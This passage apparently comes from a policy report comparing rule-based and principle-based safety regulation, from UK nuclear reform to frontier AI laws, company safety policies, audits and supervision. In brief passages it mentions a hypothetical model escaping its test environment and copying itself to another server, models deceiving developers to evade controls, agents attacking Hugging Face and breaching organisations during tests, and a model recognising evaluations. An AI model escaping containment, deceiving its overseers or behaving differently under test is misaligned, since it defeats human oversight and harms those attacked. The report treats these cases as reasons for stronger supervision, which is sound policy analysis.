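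It also appointed a panel to define which nuclear risks are tolerable and asked the regulators to revise their guidance to be "a flexible tool, not a checklist". It did not change the legal dose limits or the standard model of radiation risk. It also wants to stop consultancies from writing safety cases "to tick boxes for regulators", much as Haddon-Cave recommended for the military in 2009.

Progress has been slow. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported in September that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Some of the definitions of risk were more than 90 days late. The ONR has published a policy stressing that good practice is not prescribed in law, and has revised its guidance on safety cases (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement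 reforms*, 2026). It has also consulted on the principles its inspectors use to assess safety cases, and the final version is due in December 2026 (nuclear-news, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). In November the government still aimed to finish by the end of 2027 (Bradstock, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*, 2026).

The riskiest part of the plan may be a new legal objective for the ONR to further the government's goals on growth, climate and national security. This would give inspectors a statutory reason to hesitate before stopping a politically important project. Britain moved offshore safety to HSE after Piper Alpha to separate it from the department that promoted oil production. There are also good arguments for the objective. If an unnecessary filter delays a nuclear plant, people may breathe more pollution from gas power stations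 in the meantime, and the ONR cannot currently take that into account.

### Competent operators, expert inspectors and workers who can stop the job

Investigators mostly study safety regimes after something has gone wrong, so these cases cannot show how often well-run regimes fail. But they suggest what goal-setting depends on to work.

Goal-setting requires the operator to understand its own hazards. Pike River's managers did not, which made their freedom to choose a design dangerous. A lack of competence can also make a firm too cautious. Fingleton found that nuclear firms short of expertise used the regulator's guidance as a "crutch", because they had nobody who could defend a simpler approach. Regulators therefore have good reason to check a firm's competence before giving it discretion, for example by making new operators follow detailed rules until they show they can manage without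 them.

Inspectors need enough expertise to recognise a bad safety case and to say when a firm has done enough. The second skill gets less attention because unnecessary precautions, such as an extra filter, don't lead to inquiries. The Environment Agency, which regulates the nuclear industry's environmental effects, told ministers in 2026 that getting enough nuclear expertise would be critical to the reforms, World Nuclear News reported. The number of inspectors matters too, but doubling it at Pike River would have achieved little if the new inspectors had also assumed that the company was obeying the law.

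Workers often know things that neither managers nor inspectors do. Staff at Pike River reported methane readings, but managers did not stop production in response. At Grenfell, residents had complained about fire safety for years. Under the UK government's *Ways of working*, a set of principles for the nuclear industry, organisations should give people appropriate routes to seek a second opinion or raise concerns, but these routes are useful only if somebody has to respond.

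The power to stop work matters most when stopping is expensive. On the night of the Piper Alpha fire, two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the shared pipeline after their managers knew about the fire, and this helped to feed it. One of the managers was reluctant to shut down without approval from the company's onshore staff. After Pike River, New Zealand gave trained workers' representatives in coal mines the power to halt operations they believed put miners at risk of serious harm, so they do not have to persuade a manager who is worried about lost production.

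## How do current frontier AI laws and company policies combine rules and principles?

The main frontier AI laws in the European Union and the United States mostly use management-based regulation, in which the developer writes its own safety plan and has to follow it. Fixed rules determine which companies are covered and when they must report, but the companies largely decide how much safety is enough. This is looser than the British regime for offshore oil, under which a company cannot run a platform until HSE has accepted its safety case, because the AI laws do not require official approval before a developer trains or releases a model.

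The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can meet them. California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. New York's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, applies from January 2027. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies from the same day, but its main duties begin in 2028. The three state laws share most of their text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that they amount to a national standard in practice, because developers release their models in all three states.

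Each law contains both rules and principles, so it makes more sense to classify individual duties than whole laws. The last row covers a voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

| Duty | Wording | Rule or principle | Who fills in the detail | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: notify the Commission of a model above the compute threshold | "within two weeks" | Bright-line rule | Legislators | European Commission |
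| EU: control systemic risks | "assess and mitigate" | Principle | Developer, guided by the Code | European Commission |
| EU: protect the model from theft | "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | Principle | Developer, guided by the Code | European Commission |
| EU: report serious incidents | "without undue delay" | Principle, which the Code turns into deadlines | The Code | European Commission |
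| California and Illinois: publish a safety framework | Describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Management-based | Developer | Attorney General; in Illinois also an auditor |
| New York: publish a safety framework | Describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same topics | Management-based | Developer; a state office can add rules | State office and Attorney General |
| All three states: follow the framework | "comply with" | Whichever the developer has written | Developer | Attorney General; in Illinois also an auditor |
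| All three states: report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York and Illinois) | Rule, but with a trigger that needs judgment | Legislators | State agencies |
| All three states: do not mislead | No "materially false or misleading" statements | Principle | Courts | Attorney General |
| Illinois: have an annual audit | Has the developer "substantially complied"? | Rule to hire an auditor, who then applies a principle | Auditor | Attorney General |
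| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Voluntary promise | Company | Nobody with legal power to enforce it |

### Numbers that decide who is covered

The three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune it, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered, although neither stage would pass the threshold alone. The definition does not mention the operations used to train another model whose answers the developer used as training data, so a small model that learned from a large one might not be covered.

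Most of the serious duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, one whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A court could check that revenue from the accounts. But a start-up that had raised $5 billion and sold nothing would not have to publish a safety framework, however dangerous its model was.

California's legislators seem to have understood the trade-off in using a fixed threshold. They told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. These are the usual advantages of a bright-line rule. But the department can only recommend changes, so a threshold that no longer fits the technology will remain until the legislature acts.

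The EU is more flexible. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, poses systemic risk, but the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of its capabilities or reach. Most developers can therefore tell early how their model will be classified, and officials can change the classification where the threshold fits badly.

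### Deadlines that depend on a judgment

California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines are precise, but someone first has to decide that an incident has happened. Suppose engineers find alarming logs on a Monday, and the company's lawyers debate until Friday whether the logs show an incident under the legal definition. The company could say that it discovered the incident on Friday.

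In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, which would probably be Monday in this example. In New York, they start either at that point or at a "determination" that an incident has occurred, so a defensive company might claim the later date.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. Three of its four categories require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. If a model broke out of its test environment and copied itself onto another company's server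 without deceiving its developer or hurting anyone, the developer would probably not have to report it. When disasters are rare, a regulator most needs to learn from near misses like this one.

### The EU's broad duties and detailed code

The AI Act's main safety duties are as broadly worded as any of the FSA's Principles. A developer must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks and provide "adequate" cybersecurity. The Act leaves most of the explanation of these duties to the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with input from companies, governments and campaigners.

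The Code's Safety and Security chapter asks a developer to take these steps:

1. Write a safety and security framework and give it to the Commission's AI Office.
2. Identify the model's systemic risks, always including four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
3. Set measurable tiers of risk in advance, and decide which are acceptable.
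4. Test the model, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risks are acceptable.
5. Report the analysis and the safeguards to the AI Office.

The developer still chooses what counts as acceptable, but it must do so before seeing the results and then justify its decision to officials. The Code is more precise about incidents, replacing "without undue delay" with deadlines for an initial report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

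Signing the Code is voluntary and does not prove that a company complies with the Act. The Code works much like the FSA's confirmed industry guidance, because signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while other companies must show that their own methods are adequate. Most leading Western developers signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty. Meta still has to meet the Act's duties, so it has more freedom to choose its methods but also more risk that regulators will interpret those duties differently.

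The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. How strict the Act is in practice will depend heavily on what the Commission's officials accept as "adequate", and companies have had little time to learn this.

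### How American legislators removed the open duties

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have created a state board to issue guidance on preventing unreasonable risks and to set auditing standards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its replacement, SB 53, instead required developers to publish information. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the new bill took a "very light-touch approach" and did "not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclosed.

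California's SB 53 became weaker as it went through the legislature. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that an earlier version required a safety protocol describing the developer's testing "in specific detail", while the enacted version only requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" testing and other topics. A legislative committee recorded that the amendments also dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

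New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, required "appropriate" safeguards and prohibited a developer from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Both requirements were principles that would have applied regardless of the developer's own plan. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act follows California's model and omits both requirements.

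Hochul complained about interpretive risk. Legislators could have addressed this by specifying which safeguards were appropriate, but they probably did not know. Removing the duty made the law clearer for companies, but it also lets a developer with a weak framework comply, as long as the framework covers the ten topics and the developer follows it. The findings at the start of the California and New York laws state that collective safety depends partly on developers taking "due care", but neither law requires it.

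One of the ten topics still uses the word "adequacy", requiring a developer to describe how it reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively within the company. But the developer decides what "adequate" means, so this duty gives officials little basis for saying the safeguards fall short.

New York's law is potentially stronger than the other two because it creates an office within the state's financial regulator and lets that office write rules. The office could use this power to specify how much information a framework needs to describe something "in detail". It is less clear whether the office could also demand better safeguards, because the act specifically mentions extra reporting and publication requirements.

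### Why vague promises are safer

A developer in any of the three states can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to avoid precise promises.

Suppose a developer plans to spend ten working days testing each new model for help with biological weapons. Its framework could promise "at least ten working days" or "a period appropriate to the risk". The managers think there is a 20% chance that a competitor's launch will persuade them to stop after seven days. If they did, there would be a 50% chance of the Attorney General finding out and winning the maximum $1 million penalty. The precise promise therefore has an expected cost of

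0.2 × 0.5 × $1 million = $100,000

The vague promise costs almost nothing, because the company can argue that seven days was appropriate. If an auditor were certain to find the breach, the precise promise would cost $200,000 and the vague one would be even more attractive. The company could also promise only five days, which would look less impressive, but outsiders could check it.

The wording of the laws adds to this incentive. The ban on misleading statements has an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but the duty to follow the framework has no such exception. Suppose a developer promises ten days of testing, honestly and reasonably expecting to do it, and then tests for less time. It has a defence against the charge that its statement was misleading, but not against the charge that it broke its promise. The size of the penalty does depend on how serious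 the violation was.

State fines are small for companies of this size, which weakens the incentive. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.005% of revenue, while an EU fine could reach $600 million. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for later violations, which is still small. Bad publicity would probably hurt the developer more than a state fine, and so would a lawsuit in which an injured person used the broken promise as evidence of carelessness.

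A developer can also change its framework, but it has to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. A company that can easily withdraw a promise has less reason to make it vague, but the public can't rely on the promise as much.

Precise promises have benefits for a company. Business customers may ask for them, and safety staff can cite them in arguments with their managers.

### Do developers write vaguely for this reason?

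California privacy law has imposed a similar duty since 2004, requiring commercial websites that collect personal information to post a privacy policy and follow it. These policies are notorious for phrases such as "we may share" and "as necessary", which commit the company to very little. Companies might have written this way without the law, but the example suggests that a duty to publish and comply does not by itself produce clear promises.

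The frontier AI laws are too new to have produced much evidence. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against misaligned behaviour in models with high cyber capabilities, and the group said OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. The accusation does not establish that OpenAI broke the law, but it shows that the framework was specific enough for outsiders to notice a possible breach, while its ambiguity gave OpenAI a defence.

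Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found another way to limit its legal exposure. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. This approach lets a company separate its ambitious promises from its legally enforceable ones. The separation is incomplete because SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

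Developers were weakening precise promises before any state could enforce them, which is evidence against blaming the laws. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself room to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In May 2025, shortly before its security standard applied to a new model, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer had to protect its models against some of its own employees. SB 53 did not become law until that September. Competition and technical difficulty can therefore lead companies to loosen their promises even without the threat of legal enforcement.

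A better test would compare the frameworks that the same companies wrote for California and for the EU. The EU's Code requires measurable risk tiers, which puts more pressure on companies to be precise, but the EU's fines are also far larger, which makes breaking a commitment more expensive. If developers give the Commission exact thresholds and Californians general descriptions, the wording of the law probably matters more than the fear of fines.

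### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, when no law required one. The policy was a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a defined capability, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have specified safeguards in place. If it could not provide them, it had to hold the model back, and in some cases stop training it.

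Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, loosened this in three main ways:

- **Pausing.** Anthropic no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards are inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.
- **Safeguards for more capable models.** The policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some of the most demanding safeguards are now recommendations to the industry.
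- **Plans.** A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress towards them, but it does not treat them as binding.

In return, Anthropic committed to publishing regular Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models and explain how its safeguards address it. The policy therefore became more precise about disclosure and less so about what Anthropic would do. The state laws are similarly more precise about what companies must disclose than about what else they must do.

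Anthropic gave several reasons. It often could not tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. No company could achieve some of the strongest security measures without government help, and governments had been slower to act than Anthropic had hoped. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models while its competitors raced ahead.

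Kaplan's argument has some force if Anthropic's competitors are more careless, since a pause would then leave the most careful company behind. But every company can make this argument about the others, and if they all accept it, none of them will stop. Under the old policy, Anthropic could already lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection and posed a serious risk to the world, and version 3.0 made this exception much broader.

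Chris Painter, of the evaluation group METR, welcomed the emphasis on transparency but worried about losing fixed thresholds, warning of a "frog-boiling" effect in which danger grows gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. This is the usual argument for a bright-line rule, and it applies especially well here because the people deciding whether to stop also have a commercial interest in continuing.

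However, a fixed threshold can distort the evidence. If a test result would force a company to halt a product worth billions, its managers have a strong motive to design an easier test or to interpret an unclear result favourably. They may be more candid in a Risk Report that has no automatic consequence, but that depends on who reviews it. A report that Anthropic both writes and grades could become the kind of self-protective paperwork that Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod safety case.

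Version 3.0 appeared eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but Anthropic had already written a separate document for California, and the reasons it gave for the new version concerned competition and feasibility. The case is therefore better evidence that companies tend to loosen voluntary rules that become burdensome than it is evidence of the drafting incentive.

### Auditors who check the developer's promises

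Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety and can see unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied". The report must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff responsible for safety have real authority.

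The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law, which includes following its own framework, but does not have to decide whether that framework would prevent a catastrophe. If the framework promises that a committee will review safeguards "as appropriate", the auditor may be able to confirm only that the committee met. A more precise promise would give the auditor something to test, so a defensive developer would avoid making one. However, an experienced auditor may refuse to vouch for a promise too vague to check, or may recommend better wording, and the developer would have to publish that recommendation unless it had grounds to redact it.

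The law prohibits the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and payments that depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and could hire a different one the next year. The law also doesn't expressly stop the auditor from selling the developer other services. Andersen's fees for advising on Enron's transactions show why that could matter.

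Auditors also need standards. Illinois tells them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these are far more developed for financial accounts than for the safety of AI models. California is trying to develop the profession. SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, directs a state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

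SB 813 is meant to encourage audits but does not require any developer to have one. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". An earlier draft, as described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have created a state commission to set both minimum standards and "advanced" safety standards for auditors to apply. Under the final law, auditors propose their own methods when they apply for designation.

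Developers may still want these audits for legal protection. Under the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, so it offers less protection than a safe harbour. This seems a sensible compromise, since guaranteed protection would encourage developers to look for the most lenient auditor. But a partial defence is still worth paying for, and a company seeking one will care more about whether the report looks convincing in court than about whether it finds problems.

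### The White House accord and OpenAI's proposal

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

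The accord concerns how a company organises itself, and a company can show that it has a committee much more easily than it can show that its model is safe. The accord could still do some good, because a board committee that receives an outside auditor's report will find it harder to claim later that it did not know about a problem. But it gives officials less power than FSA officials had before 2008, when they examined banks' internal systems and left the big decisions to the banks' managers.

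In the same month, OpenAI made a more demanding proposal, calling for mandatory national rules that would require a safety case for frontier training runs. This requirement would move the main decision to an earlier stage. The state laws require most disclosures when a developer releases a model, but a model could escape control or be stolen during training.

The safety case in OpenAI's proposal would also require a developer to argue that its safeguards were good enough, whereas a developer can satisfy SB 53 by describing its safeguards and then applying them. The proposed requirement is much closer to the duty that New York removed.

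The proposal could favour OpenAI, since a large company can afford to write long safety cases and a small one may not be able to. That is a reason to limit the requirement to the most dangerous training runs. A more basic problem is that a developer would have to predict a model's abilities before the model exists, whereas an offshore operator can inspect the platform it is writing about. Officials would need enough expertise to challenge the prediction and the power to stop the training run if the prediction did not convince them. If officials lacked either, a developer would have good reason to repeat whatever they had accepted last time.

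## Which mix suits frontier AI hazards that are poorly understood?

Before OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs, *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommended a similar division of work between developers and officials.

"From Principles to Rules: A Regulatory Approach for Frontier AI" recommends that governments start mainly with principles, such as a duty to reduce the risks from frontier AI to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties would watch closely how developers complied, and governments would urgently build up their regulators' expertise. As people learned which safety practices worked, more of the requirements would become rules. The regime would cover only frontier developers, because most AI systems pose smaller and better understood risks.

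### How specific, and who decides?

For each requirement, Schuett and colleagues first ask how specific it should be at most. Detail makes sense if people understand the risk well and know what behaviour would reduce it. It also helps if firms badly need legal certainty, or if their interests conflict with the public's and they would misuse any freedom in how to comply.

They then ask whether legislators, a regulator or a body that writes voluntary standards should fill in the detail. The answer depends on who has the expertise and information, who can update the text quickly, whose interests match the public's, and who can be overseen.

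One danger is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A statute might require developers to keep this risk at an acceptable level. A regulation might also require them to test each new model for the relevant abilities and involve outside testers. A technical standard might specify the test. Schuett and colleagues think it is too early for such a detailed standard, because testing is still "more art than science".

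They apply their questions to nine safety practices that the UK government listed in 2023:

- **Fairly specific requirements** already suit what developers report about their models, how outsiders report ordinary software flaws, and how developers label AI-generated material.
- **Moderately specific requirements** suit security, where national security experts have relevant knowledge.
- **Abstract requirements** suit company policies on dangerous capabilities, model tests, safety research, the prevention of misuse, and checks on training data.

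They call their framework a coarse tool and admit substantial uncertainty about the results. It also gives no weights to conflicting considerations. For example, poorly understood risks are a reason for a vague requirement, while untrustworthy firms are a reason for a specific one. Without weights, two careful people could answer every question identically and still disagree about the conclusion.

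Regimes do not always become more rules-based as they mature. American nuclear regulators began with specific rules, which did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident, and moved towards principles from the 1990s. But those regulators at first knew more than the industry, because the military had developed the technology. AI regulators know less than the companies, so they are poorly placed to start with detailed rules. There are also only a few frontier developers, so each requirement would rarely be applied, which on Kaplow's account favours principles.

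### Do the seven assumptions still hold?

The recommendation depends on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be better if some of them are wrong. Two of the assumptions are that frontier risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and that many safety practices are immature. Both still look right. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 during a test that was supposed to isolate them. The same month, according to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. A rule that applied only when a company released a model could easily have missed this kind of danger, because it arose during testing.

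They also assume that developers are best placed to invent new safeguards. This is probably still true, because developers have the models, many of the leading researchers and more money than universities. But a company that can invent a safeguard will not necessarily pay to use it. The assumption that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest also looks right, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened safety promises partly because of competition.

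Regulators still have limited expertise and information, but more than they had in 2024. The European Commission can now demand documents and evaluate models itself. The UK has an institute that tests frontier models, though Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, point out that the government set it up without regulating frontier development. They propose a flexible, principles-based regulator for frontier development.

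The most important assumption in the case for principles is that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. Some work is easier to check than to do, as when a teacher marks a mathematical proof that she could not have written. But a safety case can omit the worst hazard even if every line in it is true, and an official who has never thought of that hazard will not notice. In 2006, FSA officials would probably have judged RBS's financial resources adequate. The assumption therefore holds for mistakes that an expert would recognise, but not for hazards that nobody has imagined. Detailed rules would miss those hazards too, so the assumption is still a reason to prefer principles, but a weaker one than it first appears.

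Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can handle legal uncertainty because of their size. Muchmore's *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design* suggests that people worry too much about legal uncertainty, since they constantly deal with factual uncertainty. But a company that can handle uncertainty may still respond badly to it. In Calfee and Craswell's model, a firm might overspend on compliance or spend nothing. A rich developer can also hire lawyers to exploit ambiguities.

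### Can close supervision replace trust?

Black's trust paradox makes the recommendation harder to defend. She holds that principles need trust between firms and the regulator, but Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' interests conflict with the public's. They recognise that this conflict might lead companies to misinterpret principles to suit themselves, which could favour rules, or to game rules, which could favour principles. They rely on close supervision to make principles workable.

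Supervision can replace one part of the trust Black describes. A regulator that can read test results, question engineers and run its own tests need not trust a developer to do more than the minimum. But developers also need to trust the regulator to apply principles predictably, and intrusive supervision does not create that trust. If an official has wide discretion and never explains her decisions, a nervous company will have its lawyers answer her questions, and she will learn less than she would from talking frankly with an engineer.

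Officials can become more predictable without trusting developers more. They can publish the reasons for their decisions, treat similar companies alike, allow appeals, and promise leniency for honest mistakes that companies report quickly.

*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* treats supervision as a last resort because it gives public servants discretion that outsiders often cannot check. A government should use it only if nothing else would achieve the objective, the objective outweighs the dangers of that discretion, and supervision could work. The article concludes that frontier AI meets this test. Ritchie and colleagues, and Schuett and colleagues, reach compatible conclusions, but all three works have links to the Centre for the Governance of AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

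Effective supervision is the hardest condition to meet, and hiring more supervisors will not be enough. Britain had one financial regulator for every 11,000 people working in finance in 1980 and one for every 300 by 2011, according to *The dog and the frisbee*, a speech by two Bank of England officials (Haldane and Madouros, 2012). They would prefer fewer supervisors with much more experience, since good judgment depends on rules of thumb that people learn over many years. Nobody has that kind of experience with AI catastrophes, so a new regulator would have to train its staff on near misses and simulated emergencies, and recruit some people who had supervised other dangerous industries.

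Staffing the regulator would probably not cost much by the industry's standards. Suppose it assigns eight people to each of six developers and employs another 30 centrally, 78 in all. At $500,000 each, they would cost $39 million a year, or about 0.2% of one developer's revenue if that revenue is $20 billion. Finding 78 suitable people would be harder, because developers want to hire them too.

Officials who oversee frontier AI developers would need more than the documents a company chooses to send. They should be able to see raw test results, try models before the company's staff use them widely, inspect logs and interview employees without a manager present. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors at power plants and limits how long they stay at one plant so that they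 do not become too close to its staff.

Supervisors also need powers between a written request and a complete shutdown. If their only serious option would cost a company billions, they will hesitate to use it. They should be able to order another test, restrict a risky feature, delay a launch for a week or stop a training run. The EU has many of these powers on paper, while US states would need new laws.

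### The case for simple rules

Haldane and Madouros, by contrast, argue that regulators who face a complex and uncertain world should rely on simple rules, because complicated ones depend on knowledge that nobody has. They give the example of a dog, which can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant.

Their best evidence compares two ways to measure whether a bank has enough capital. The simple ratio divides capital by total assets and counts every asset equally. The risk-weighted ratio gives safer assets less weight. Suppose a bank has £100 billion of assets and £4 billion of capital, so its simple ratio is 4%. If its own risk models give the assets an average weight of 50%, its risk-weighted ratio is £4 billion / £50 billion = 8%. If new models cut the average weight to 25%, the risk-weighted ratio doubles to 16%, although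 the bank has no more capital than before.

Haldane and Madouros looked at about 100 of the world's largest banks, 37 of which failed or needed government intervention in the financial crisis. Before the crisis, the banks that failed had simple ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors, a statistically significant difference. The risk-weighted ratios of the two groups did not differ significantly.

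A complicated model fitted to a short record can treat chance variation as a lasting pattern. In a simulation, Haldane and Madouros generated asset prices from a known formula and then tried to predict how much the prices would vary. A model of the correct form predicted better than a much simpler one only with more than 400 years of daily data.

"The Dog and the Frisbee" (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) blames complex rulebooks for defensive behaviour. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may send a patient to hospital unnecessarily. This protects the doctor but exposes the patient to infection. The paper suggests that bank supervisors behaved similarly, monitoring so many small risks that they overlooked ones that could destroy a bank.

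This argument might seem to apply even more strongly to AI, because there is no long record of AI catastrophes to build a model from. Some campaigners want simple prohibitions. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. One suggested red line would keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Schuett and colleagues mention other possible rules, such as a list of forbidden capabilities or a cap on the computing power used for training.

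But the bank evidence is mixed. Among about 8,500 mostly small American banks, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the simple ratio did not reliably do so. Haldane and Madouros suggest that complex measures may work better for simple banks, or that the minimum simple ratio American banks already had to meet may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets. If the second explanation is right, the simple ratio predicted failure best where international rules did not yet require it, and might have predicted it less well once they did.

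Haldane and Madouros also leave room for judgment, proposing simpler rules so that supervisors can use more of it. Rehm, in *U.K.'s Haldane*, reported that many people had misunderstood the speech, in which Haldane offered banks simpler rules and less intrusive oversight in exchange for structural reform. Muchmore likewise separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex law. A broad principle and a one-line rule are both simple, and a regulator can use them together.

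### Thresholds that age and tests that people can game

A bank's capital absorbs its losses, so even a crude ratio measures something that matters. Nobody has found an equally good measure for AI. Computing power is easy to count, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less of it. Suppose the amount they need falls by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, so an equally dangerous model would then be below both the American and European thresholds.

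A limit on a model's capabilities would go out of date more slowly, but someone has to measure those capabilities. As a warning about gaming, Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which installed software in its diesel cars that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. An AI model may also behave differently under test without anyone intending it to. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested.

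Simple rules are safer when they don't depend on measuring danger. A ban on giving AI control of nuclear weapons and a deadline for reporting a break-in both apply regardless of how capable the model is. But a few rules of this kind would not cover most of a developer's decisions.

### Binding principles over non-binding rules

In *Rules and Principles* (2002), John Braithwaite, who also worked on the nursing-home study, proposes another way to combine rules and principles. He argues that rules give more certainty than principles when an activity is simple and stable and does not involve large economic interests. Principles give more certainty when it is complex, changing and worth a lot of money, because well-paid advisers can play one detailed rule off against another. Binding principles that govern non-binding rules give even more certainty, especially if regulators and firms meet often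 enough to develop a shared understanding. Certainty here is best understood as the ability to predict how officials will apply and enforce a requirement, which is the definition in *Certainty and Discretion in New Zealand Regulation*.

For example, a binding principle could require a developer to protect its model from theft, while a non-binding rule could recommend that two employees approve any request to copy the model. If the second employee approves every request without checking it, the developer follows the rule but breaches the principle. If the developer has invented a safer method, it can use that instead of following the rule and explain why.

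The UK government's review found that existing regimes combine goals with non-binding guidelines and safe harbours. However, the nuclear industry shows that guidance can easily become a requirement when a firm fears that officials will reject anything else. Under Braithwaite's approach, officials would need to approve some departures from the rules and publish their reasons, so that other firms believed they had a choice. Punishing a developer that followed the published rule in good faith could also seem unfair. A regulator could penalise developers only if they knew the rule was not working, and otherwise just require them to improve.

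Frontier AI as a whole fits Braithwaite's description of a complex, changing and valuable activity, but some of the duties it requires are simple. The table's allocation is an inference from the evidence on finance, industrial safety and nursing homes, and from Schuett and colleagues' analysis. Nobody has tested it on AI developers.

| Duty | What a rule can fix | What needs a principle |
|---|---|---|
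| Report incidents | The events that trigger a report, and the deadline | Whether to report something nobody foresaw |
| Secure the model weights | Minimum controls | How much protection likely attackers make necessary |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | When to test, for what, and who takes part | How hard to look |
| Have adequate safeguards | When a safety case is due | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
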